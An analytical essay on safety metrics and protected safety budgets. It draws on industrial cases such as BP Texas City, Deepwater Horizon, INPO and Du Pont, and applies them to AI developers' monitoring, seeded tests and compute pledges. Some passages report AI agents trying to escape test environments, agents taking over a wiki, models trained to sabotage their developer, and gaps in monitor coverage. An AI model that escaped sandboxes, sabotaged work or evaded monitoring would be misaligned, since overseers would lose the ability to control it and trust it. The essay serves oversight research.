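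One of their hypothetical companies has 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours. Another has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8, and a client would probably hire the second. But the 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, overlap. They are 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. If the two were equally safe, the smaller one would still have at least 7 of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To estimate a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

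Hallowell and colleagues say their data cover 3.26 trillion hours. That can't be right, because ten companies would need over 100 million full-time workers to reach that total. The confidence intervals don't depend on that figure. The finding about deaths is less certain, because deaths are so rare that a real association could easily go undetected.

### Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people. The same vent system had released flammable vapour at least eight times in the previous decade without a disaster.

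BP later funded the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the panel found that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries and wrongly taken this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, for example by inspecting pipes, and a refinery can prevent many falls without doing that.

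Other records would have given a better picture. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the panel's consultants found overdue equipment tests, dangerously thin pipes that staff had ignored, and a failure to learn from near misses at all five of BP's American refineries. Even allowing for hindsight, BP could have counted the overdue tests in 2004.

Transocean, a drilling contractor, paid its executives partly according to such rates. Its rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of whom worked for Transocean. The company nevertheless told shareholders that 2010 was "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". The US financial regulator asked for a fuller basis for this claim, according to Transocean's reply (2011).

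Safety made up a quarter of the executives' target bonus. Half of that depended on the recordable injury rate and half on a measure of how bad each incident could have been, from 1 point for first aid to 30 for a death. The figures below come from a later letter from Transocean (2011). The 2008 severity rate shown was recalculated with the later method.

| Year | Recordable injury rate | Potential severity rate | Deaths |
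|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 2 |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 |

The injury rate and the severity rate both improved every year while deaths rose from two to nine. The severity rate should have corrected for the injury rate's failure to reflect serious events, but it counted a potentially fatal incident only as much as thirty first-aid cases. Transocean's incidents scored 7,133 points in 2010. Even if each of the nine deaths had scored 30 points separately, together they would have been less than 4% of the total.

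Under the formula, the executives would have received 115% of the safety target. The board's pay committee cancelled the part based on injuries but kept the part based on severity, so they still received 67.4%. The committee had been stricter in earlier years, when fewer people died, paying nothing for safety in 2008 and no bonus at all in 2009. Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* that, after press coverage, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to the victims' families.

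### What the oil industry counts now

After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and use new safety indicators. It also asked for an industry-wide standard. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, published Recommended Practice 754, which groups safety indicators into four tiers.

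| Tier | What a company counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | A release of gas kills a worker |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A smaller release injures someone who then needs medical treatment |
| 3 | Challenges to the defences | Pressure passes its safe limit and a relief valve opens |
| 4 | The condition of the safety work itself | The share of inspections done on time |

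Events in the lower rows happen more often and usually come earlier. A plant might go ten years without a tier 1 leak while its relief valves open several times a month, so a change in tier 3 shows up much sooner. At an AI developer, a tier 3 event might be a filter stopping an agent as it tries to leave its test environment. The filter worked, but whatever should have kept the agent from trying had already failed.

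Companies report tiers 1 and 2 in a standard form that outsiders can compare. They use tiers 3 and 4 mainly inside each plant, because every plant has different equipment and sets its own measures. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders compare companies on the rarest events, so their comparisons have the same statistical weakness as those based on injury rates.

Some industries also share leading indicators. In August 2024 the INGAA Foundation (2024), which serves American gas-pipeline companies, added "high-energy control assessments" to the set of indicators it had first issued two years earlier. An inspector looks at hazards that could kill, such as a suspended load, and records how many have a control that still works if somebody makes a mistake. The result is the percentage of hazards with such a control, so a month without accidents doesn't improve it.

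Evidence that leading indicators predict disasters is limited. Hallowell and colleagues acknowledge having used the recordable injury rate to test which indicators were predictive. If that rate varies almost entirely by chance, those tests don't prove much. The better argument for leading indicators is that a company can act on them directly. An overdue inspection is worth doing even if the number of overdue inspections doesn't predict next year's accidents.

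### Why more near-miss reports can be good news

In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its way to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports, and it still does. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts remove the names, return a proof of receipt and warn the FAA about urgent hazards. If the FAA later pursues a pilot who reported the event within ten days, the receipt generally protects the pilot from a fine or suspension.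 The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

With protection like this, reports can rise while the danger falls. Suppose a company has 40 near misses in a year and staff report 10% of them, or 4. The next year it has 30, but staff now trust the system and report 60%, or 18. A manager who had promised to reduce reports would appear to have failed. Low counts can also result from under-reporting, a known problem in American injury records, according to BCSP SHIFT's *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation of U.S. Company*.

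More reports can also mean more danger. To tell the difference, a company needs a second source that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. AI developers have monitors for this, as airlines have flight recorders. Suppose a monitor finds 30 near misses in a quarter, staff report 20, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 20 that staff reported, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all near misses, there were about 50. The two lists together contain 38, so both missed about 12.

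This method, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an event more likely to be on the other. Obvious misbehaviour tends to be on both, so the estimate of 50 is probably too low. The same problem affects OpenAI's report that its monitor caught everything employees had noticed. With that overlap, the method would estimate that the monitor missed nothing.

Public incident counts for AI developers mostly reflect how much each company discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models), 3 from an OpenAI post, and 2 that companies shared anonymously. Of the 21 from Anthropic, 13 involve one model, Mythos Preview. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

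In September 2026 outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had been using. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*. Researchers tend to publish what is new or interesting, but a near-miss system also needs repeated reports of the same fault, because they show that nobody has fixed it.

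### Planting problems on purpose

Even a good reporting system leaves the total number of problems uncertain. In a seeded test, staff plant a known number of problems, so they can calculate the share that gets caught without waiting for an accident. Airports do this by inserting images of guns and bombs into the X-rays of real luggage and recording how many screeners spot.

Suppose an AI developer plants 20 invented transcripts of agents misbehaving among its ordinary traffic over a quarter, without telling the reviewers, and they catch 18. The catch rate is 90%, but 20 is a small sample. Hallowell and colleagues use the Wilson interval for injury rates, and it works here too:

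[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval is (0.996 ± 0.163) ÷ 1.192, or 70% to 97%. The company can tell its board that the defence catches most problems of this kind, but not that it catches nine out of ten.

| Caught | Catch rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
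| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

A perfect score on 20 planted problems is still compatible with missing almost one problem in six. A drop from 18 one quarter to 14 the next would arise by chance about one time in four, though managers would probably demand an explanation for it. Planting more problems or combining several quarters makes the scores more reliable, and planting more takes little work when each problem is only a transcript.

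The catch rate can also be used to estimate the total number of real problems. If reviewers found 9 real problems in the same quarter, a 90% catch rate suggests that there were 10 in all, with a range of 9 to 13 based on the interval. This estimate is reliable only if the planted problems are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

Airport security shows how much a test's difficulty matters. In 2015, news reports revealed that undercover government testers had carried fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners who are good at spotting a fake threat image inserted into an X-ray scan may still miss an object hidden on a person. Even a small test can reveal a very bad defence, since the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate in these 70 attempts is 1% to 12%.

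A seeded test should also continue until a human reviewer makes a decision. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on invented attacks, but as of early 2026 Anthropic had published only how often the monitor flagged them, not how often they reached a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a reviewer sees it. If a monitor flags 90% of planted problems, the filters pass on 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they see, the company catches about 65% of the planted problems.

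In a more elaborate test, Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, then put them and two normal models through its usual pre-deployment audit. The full audit caught all three saboteurs, but the automated auditing agent caught only one by itself, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026). The normal models tested for false alarms, since an auditor that flagged every model would also catch every saboteur. With only three saboteurs, the confidence interval for the full audit's detection rate is 44% to 100%, so the result shows that people added something to the automated audit but not how reliable the full audit is.

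Catch rates go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so a rate measured on last spring's model may be too high for the current one.

### Five indicators for an AI developer

Someone has to check each figure, so a small set is easier to keep accurate. These five cover the main kinds of preventive safety work.

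| Indicator | How people could game it | What would expose that |
|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations revalidated on schedule | Sign tests off without reading transcripts, or retire the difficult ones | An engineer from another team repeats the check on a random sample and reviews the retired tests |
| Share of agent activity covered by monitoring | Leave unmonitored systems out of the total | Finance staff compare the total with records of all computing power used to run models |
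| Time to detection | Stop searching for old incidents, or start the clock at the first alert | Testers time seeded problems from the moment they plant them |
| Overdue corrective actions | Move deadlines, or close actions without fixing anything | An auditor counts from the original deadline and retests some closed actions |
| Seeded-test catch rate | Plant easy problems, or warn the reviewers | A separate team designs the problems and keeps the dates secret |

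Time to detection is the easiest to misread. It includes only incidents that somebody found, so a company that searches harder can get a worse average. For example, Anthropic's average would look better if its staff had never found the January break-in, which took much longer to discover than the false police tip. Seeded tests avoid this because a problem that nobody catches counts as a miss.

Coverage is hard to measure because it depends on counting total activity correctly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out the contractor traffic on which its biology filters were not running. A coverage figure calculated only for the systems in that report could have been excellent even though the filters missed 133 million conversations. The monitoring team therefore shouldn't decide what counts as activity.

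Reports of overdue actions should include their severity, because three overdue repairs to a sandbox matter more than thirty overdue updates to a manual. Managers should see which serious action is the oldest, as well as the number of overdue actions.

The indicators are more informative together. If monitoring covers 80% of activity and the company catches 65% of the problems in that activity, it catches about half of all problems, assuming they are spread evenly. A team could raise coverage by sending reviewers twice as many alerts, but the catch rate would fall if the reviewers started skimming. People will game figures more when those figures decide a bonus or a launch, as an error budget does, than when managers use them only to find weak spots.

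### What AI developers publish

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish all five figures regularly, though both have published some of them. Anthropic's coverage rates are credible because they are unflattering, as low as 0.2% for some internal traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside review of OpenAI, conducted over three weeks in July and August 2026 with access to the company's code and staff, partly to estimate how much of its agent activity was monitored.

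*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates from that exercise. The monitor could read 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It could read between 75% and 94% of traffic from agents that staff ran through another internal route, using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, though that estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI had earlier reported that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. The figures show how much a coverage rate depends on which activity a company includes, but OpenAI's earlier figure wasn't necessarily wrong, since the dates differ and the definitions of traffic may too.

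Outside evaluators may soon do this more often. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) takes Apollo Research's plan to place evaluators inside companies and applies it to monitoring. It lists six specific claims to test, beginning with whether monitors cover every internal use. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo has a commercial interest in the idea, but a developer measuring its own coverage has at least as strong an interest in the result.

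## Budgets that protect preventive work

Measuring the defences does little good if nobody has time to repair the faults that turn up. A protected budget is money, staff time or computing power that a company can't move to other uses without a special decision. The best-known attempt by an AI developer to create one was a promise of computing power, which by most accounts the company didn't keep.

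### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. The economist Li Gan writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

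Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, though some of its members continued similar work elsewhere in the company. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

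Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. He didn't say how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI also formed a committee to advise on safety decisions. The report is probably broadly right, because although it relied on unnamed sources, Leike complained about the same shortage under his own name.

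Even managers who wanted to keep this promise would have had trouble telling whether they had, because it could mean a fifth of the 2023 chips for the whole period or an average of a twentieth of them each year. Under the wording, the company could also have left most of the computing time to the fourth year.

The pledge also applied to a fixed amount of computing power, although the business was growing very fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that spending on computing roughly triples each year at OpenAI and quadruples at Anthropic. The table assumes that a company sets aside 20% of today's computing power and that its total computing power then grows at one of those rates.

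| Years after the promise | Share if the total triples each year | Share if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A company that kept such a promise in full could therefore be giving the team about 2% of its computing power two years later. The team's share would actually fall somewhat more steeply, because the same spending buys more computing as chips get cheaper.

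### What developers spend now

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12%. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators track such figures.

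The 6% figure for safety's share of research computing is the company's own estimate for about a week, and it excludes the computing power that serves customers. Gan reports that, in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research used all of that 73%, safety's share of the total would be about 4%.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. The 6% figure doesn't contradict him, since some safety work, such as reading transcripts, uses hardly any computing power. But the two are hard to compare because he doesn't define how he measures effort.

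OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing load, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that figure applies only to monitored work, and monitored work is half of the company's computing, the total load rises by 10%. Either increase is large. OpenAI accepted the extra load within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but keeping the monitoring after two years without an incident will be a harder test.

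Figures on staff are less complete. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused its exit terms, told Goldman in August 2024 that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo's count is one person's estimate and excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products.

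Team names are a poor guide to how much staff time goes to safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety with research. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team that month, but OpenAI says the team remains. By OpenAI's own count, staff time on safety still rose that year. The merger may matter more for who controls that time, since a manager in charge of both safety and research can move people from one to the other without asking anyone.

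Computing power is even easier to move. Gan quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which describes the company's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. This makes efficient use of expensive chips, but it also means the company can switch them from safety work to serving customers from one day to the next.

Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), explains that the law requires the company to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing's disclosures about the public benefit describe effort, not results. He also notes that the filing admits human oversight can fail under pressure for productivity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic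 Files Its S-1*, thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, investors who bought shares on that description may resist when the company does make them.

### Checking where the computing power went

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how outsiders could check a developer's figures. The developer would log every computing job with its owner, chips and running time, then sort the jobs by purpose. It might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't make models more capable. An outside auditor would verify the result. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move into financial filings or another channel where misreporting has legal consequences.

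The proposal was designed to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a safety budget is also vulnerable to mislabelling. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so the work could be labelled either way. Under the proposal's rule, any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Without such a rule, a developer could double its reported safety budget by renaming projects.

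Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, an audit could keep the error to about 6% even if the company were trying to cheat. That is accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capabilities work, but it would be a poor check on a safety share of 6%, because the error could be as large as the share itself.

Annual averages can hide a different problem. Suppose a safety team gets 11% of the chips for 47 weeks and none in the five weeks before launches. Its average for the year is 9.9%, so the company would appear to have nearly kept a promise of 10%, even though the team had no chips when it most needed to run tests.

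### Taking it from customers or from research

Gan models a lab that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from capability research or from customers. Taking it from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays their access to better models.

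Giving safety a larger share delays the lab less than one might expect, because in this model research speed rises only with the square root of computing power. At the starting split, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If the lab doubled safety's share to 10% and took all of the increase from capability research, this would take about 18.6 months under the model's equations.

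Gan finds that once capability research uses more than about 64% of a lab's computing power, it is cheaper to take computing power for preventive work from that research than from serving customers. Gan also finds that one lab is above that level, since its accounts show at least 73% of its computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers. The threshold depends on several assumptions, including how quickly customers could use chips that research no longer needs.

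In the model, safety research also reduces risk more when it is funded early, because its findings lower the danger in every later month. With early spending at customers' expense, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a milder assumption. These figures come from a scenario built on judgements about risk, so they are better for comparing policies than for estimating the danger. The advice to spend early doesn't apply to upkeep, which needs steady funding because a company can't check next year's monitors this year.

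### Du Pont and the Lima refinery

A large maintenance budget doesn't necessarily protect preventive work. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared itself with the best performers in its industry. It spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant, yet its plants' uptime was 10–15% lower. Du Pont also had more maintenance workers per dollar of plant than any of those companies, but its mechanics worked more overtime.

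Repenning and Sterman explain how cost cuts, such as those that followed the 1973 oil crisis, can produce this result. When a critical pump breaks, the plant has to fix it, so a manager with less money can cut only planned maintenance. More pumps then break, and repairs take up more of the budget. A safety team that pays for both incidents and upkeep from one budget has the same problem, however large the budget.

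A team at Du Pont built a simulation of this process and turned it into a game. Within a few hours, players who cut planned maintenance saved money for a while and then saw their plant break down. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. Plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%.

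The plants were not assigned at random, and those with better managers or the most waste to remove may have joined first, so the programme probably deserves credit for only part of the difference. Success also hurt the programme. One member of the team predicted, "As soon as you get the problems down, people will be taken away", and company-wide job cuts did later limit the programme's growth.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, started using the game in 1994, after years of cost cutting. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. The managers, who had seen the same rise in the game, kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One group of workers had known for eight years how to stop the refinery burning off butane. The fix took them two weeks and $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year.

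A table of the refinery's results gives a return of 143 to 1, but its figures, $43 million of new value a year for $320,000, make it 134 to 1. That error matters less than what the $320,000 covers. If the refinery normally spent $20 million a year on maintenance (an invented figure), the early 30% rise alone would have cost $3 million. BP also announced in 1996 that it would close the site, which gave those who stayed an unusually strong reason to make it work. Lima is good evidence that a neglected plant can recover, but the size of the return is doubtful.

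If BP had judged the programme on cost alone after six months, it would probably have cancelled it. A budget for preventive work therefore has to be protected for longer than the period in which the work makes the accounts look worse.

### How coping with a cut invites the next one

Even a patient, wealthy organisation can fail to fund prevention. The university that Lyneis and Sterman studied had a long time horizon, a large endowment and a social mission, but it passed up many energy-saving projects that would have paid for themselves. It had fallen into the capability trap, in which poor performance leaves an organisation without the money and skills to improve.

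Staff can make such a trap worse by coping well. Suppose a maintenance department loses 5% of its budget and postpones some inspections. Nothing visibly breaks, so the finance office reasonably concludes that the department could spare the money, and cuts another 5% the next year. If the first failures appear after three years of these cuts, the budget is 14% smaller and has to cover the breakdowns too. An engineer who keeps 40 safety tests running after losing a colleague gives her managers the same misleading evidence. She would do better to send them a list of the checks she has stopped doing.

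Lyneis and Sterman conclude that an organisation escapes only if it invests enough, for long enough, to pass a tipping point. The hypothetical test team from the worked example illustrates both conditions. Suppose its process capability has fallen from 1 to 0.8 and its weekly target is still 30. Each person now needs 37.5 hours for production and has 2.5 left for upkeep, so the team's capability is still falling. The company lends the team helpers who do only upkeep.

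| Weekly hours of help per team member | Months of help before the team can recover alone |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never enough |
| 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 4 |
| 20 | 3 |

With 5 hours of help, the team keeps declining no matter how long the helpers stay. With 10 hours, it recovers if they stay for six months but declines again if they leave after five months. A company that divides a modest sum among many struggling teams may therefore rescue none of them, and its managers may wrongly conclude that extra funding doesn't work.

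### Google's cap and error budget

Google protects improvement work by limiting the work that crowds it out. Its site reliability engineers are supposed to spend no more than half their time on operations, such as answering alerts and handling requests. They spend the rest on changes that reduce the need for such work. If operations take more than half, the team that built the service has to take some of that work back.

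A safety team could use the same rule. If six people have 240 hours a week and spend 160 of them on alerts and launch tests, they are 40 hours over the 120-hour cap. Product teams would have to supply those 40 hours, which would give them a reason to fix the agents that keep setting off false alarms. They could spend the time repairing test servers, for instance, but they shouldn't judge alerts about their own agents.

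Google also uses an error budget, which is the amount of failure a service may have before releases stop:

allowed failure = (1 − availability target) × length of the period.

A service with a 99.9% uptime target can fail for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days. While some of those minutes remain, developers can release new features. Once they run out, ordinary releases stop until the service is back within its target, though urgent repairs can continue. The company agrees on the limit in advance, so nobody has to argue for caution in the week of a launch.

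An AI developer could set a monthly allowance for failures of its defences, since it can't set one for serious accidents and most months would have none to count anyway. For example, it might require every route by which staff run agents to be monitored 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 unmonitored minutes a month. Once a route had used up those minutes, nobody could add new tools there until someone had fixed the gap. Some faults, such as a known hole in a sandbox, should have no allowance.

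Under such a rule, when Anthropic's biology filters were off for some contractor traffic, that traffic would have used up its monthly allowance in the first hour. But a measure based on the filters' own logs might have shown no failure, because the logging was off too. The rule works only if someone tests the measure, perhaps by planting problems for it to detect.

The allowance would also be harder to enforce than at Google, because a gap in monitoring doesn't bother customers the way an outage does. A manager told to stop a launch because of such a gap will probably ask for an exception. If senior managers usually grant it, the allowance will rarely stop a launch.

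### Independent money, and a fund that Congress raided

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. The accident board found that the shuttle's safety staff got their resources from the programme they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

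A programme manager who is late and over budget can save money by ordering fewer analyses. Reviewers who depend on that manager's budget know this, even if nobody mentions it. Separate funding removes that pressure, but it doesn't protect reviewers from senior leaders. The board also found that the shuttle programme had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, largely because of decisions made above it.

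Anthropic has an unusual governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to the company's prospectus, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. Electing directors also gives the trust little direct say in how many people repair tests. To give safety work the independence recommended for NASA, a board could set the safety budget itself, separately from the research budget.

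Even a budget written into law can be cut or diverted. In 2010, the US Affordable Care Act created a Prevention and Public Health Fund that received money each year without a new vote. The fund was due to receive $16.75 billion from 2013 to 2021. In 2012, Congress cut $6.25 billion of that, or 37%, to help pay doctors who treat Medicare patients. In 2013, the government spent about $454 million, nearly half of the fund's money for that year, on enrolling people in new health insurance.

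Doctors' pay and insurance are reasonable uses of the money, and insurance may also prevent some illness. But doctors would have noticed a pay cut immediately, while few people could name a disease they would get because a prevention grant had ended. Automatic payments meant that nobody had to fight for the fund's money each year, but they also made the fund a convenient way to pay for other things.

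### Rules that would make protection last

Each way of losing a protected budget suggests a rule against it.

| How the protection fails | A rule that would make this harder |
|---|---|
| The company grows and the promised amount doesn't | Promise a share of the computing power in use, and say exactly what counts |
| Managers borrow the chips before each launch | Measure the share every week and give safety jobs equal priority |
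| Incidents and repairs use up the money | Keep a separate budget for upkeep |
| Managers cancel it while costs are still rising | Commit for at least two years |
| The budget belongs to a manager whose launch it could delay | Give control to someone with no launch to deliver |
| Someone finds a more urgent use | Require a board decision, and publish the amount and the date of repayment |

Returning borrowed resources is particularly important for computing power, because a team can't save unused chip-hours for later. A team that gives up 1,000 chip-hours in March should get a claim on 1,000 in April, because otherwise the loan is a cut to its budget.

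These rules also make it harder to stop useless work. A monitor that misses every seeded problem could keep its guaranteed funding for two more years. The company could let safety managers move money freely between preventive tasks but make it hard to move money out of prevention. Managers would then have less reason to defend a bad test, because they could end it and still have the budget for a better one.

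People can override the budget rules they wrote, and sometimes they should. A company that is about to run out of cash may be right to spend its safety budget on staying in business. The rules make such a decision visible and record who made it, which would at least have made it easier to follow what happened to OpenAI's pledge.

### Whether companies offset the extra work

Some people object that extra safety work achieves little because companies respond by doing less themselves. A simple model supports them. Suppose a company spends s on prevention and outsiders, such as charities, contribute work worth g. The chance of an accident is p₀ with no prevention and falls as the total rises, at a rate set by k. An accident would cost the company L. The company's expected cost is

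s + L × p₀ × e^(−(s + g)/k),

and it is lowest when

s + g = k × ln(L × p₀ ÷ k).

The right-hand side doesn't contain g, so outside work leaves the total unchanged, and the company cuts its own spending by a dollar for every dollar it receives. If L is $1 billion, p₀ is 10% and k is $20 million (all invented values), the total is $32.2 million. If outsiders contribute $10 million, the company spends $22.2 million.

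A protected budget can fail in the same way, because it adds nothing unless it exceeds what the company would have spent anyway. This company would have spent $32.2 million a year on prevention, so a guarantee of $25 million would change nothing, while a guarantee of $40 million would add $7.8 million.

Evidence from outside AI suggests that offsetting can be large. The economist Brian Knight found in 2002 that American states cut their own road spending by nearly as much as they received in federal highway grants. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that government grants to charities reduced private donations by about three-quarters of the grants' value, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. But many other studies of grants to local governments have found that most of the money stays where it was meant to go. No comparable study of AI developers exists.

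The model assumes that outsiders do the same work as the company and that the company already knows the risk. Neither assumption holds when outsiders find a danger that the company had missed. If their discovery doubles the company's estimate of p₀ to 20%, the best total spending rises from $32.2 million to $46.1 million, and the company pays the difference. OpenAI's spending on monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. Legal liability that doubled L would have the same effect.

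Offsetting is therefore most likely for work that a developer would soon have done anyway, such as building a better filter for a fault its customers complain about. It is less likely for independent tests of a company's monitors or research with no commercial use. The simplest way to detect offsetting inside a company is to publish its total spending on prevention, protected or not, for the year before the guarantee and each year after.

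## Pressure from insurers, auditors, regulators and courts

The more an accident would cost a company, the more the company gains by preventing it. Outsiders can raise that cost, and they can also make neglect expensive before an accident happens. An insurer can charge a careless company more, an inspector can expose overdue repairs, a regulator can order the repairs, and a court can make the company pay for harm. American nuclear power plants have faced all four kinds of pressure for more than forty years.

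### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other operators realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them. In December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

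At that time INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About 20 people spent two weeks studying a plant's data and two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They looked at maintenance and training, watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and checked whether the plant had fixed its known problems. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

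INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president read out all the grades to the 26 utilities' chief executives in a closed room, and anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1. A plant manager could therefore win praise for good upkeep in a year when nothing happened, and chief executives had a personal reason to ask about overdue repairs.

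The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to their plants and losses from interrupted power. It looks at the grades at least once a year and charges the sites with the best grades less. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO.

When a visit or its continuous monitoring reveals a serious enough gap, INPO records the causes and works with the plant to close it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

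But peer pressure can be slow. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The utility's leaders kept their posts until 1988, after the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had shut the plant. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), INPO forced them out by passing damaging information to the NRC. INPO had to rely on the NRC's power to close plants.

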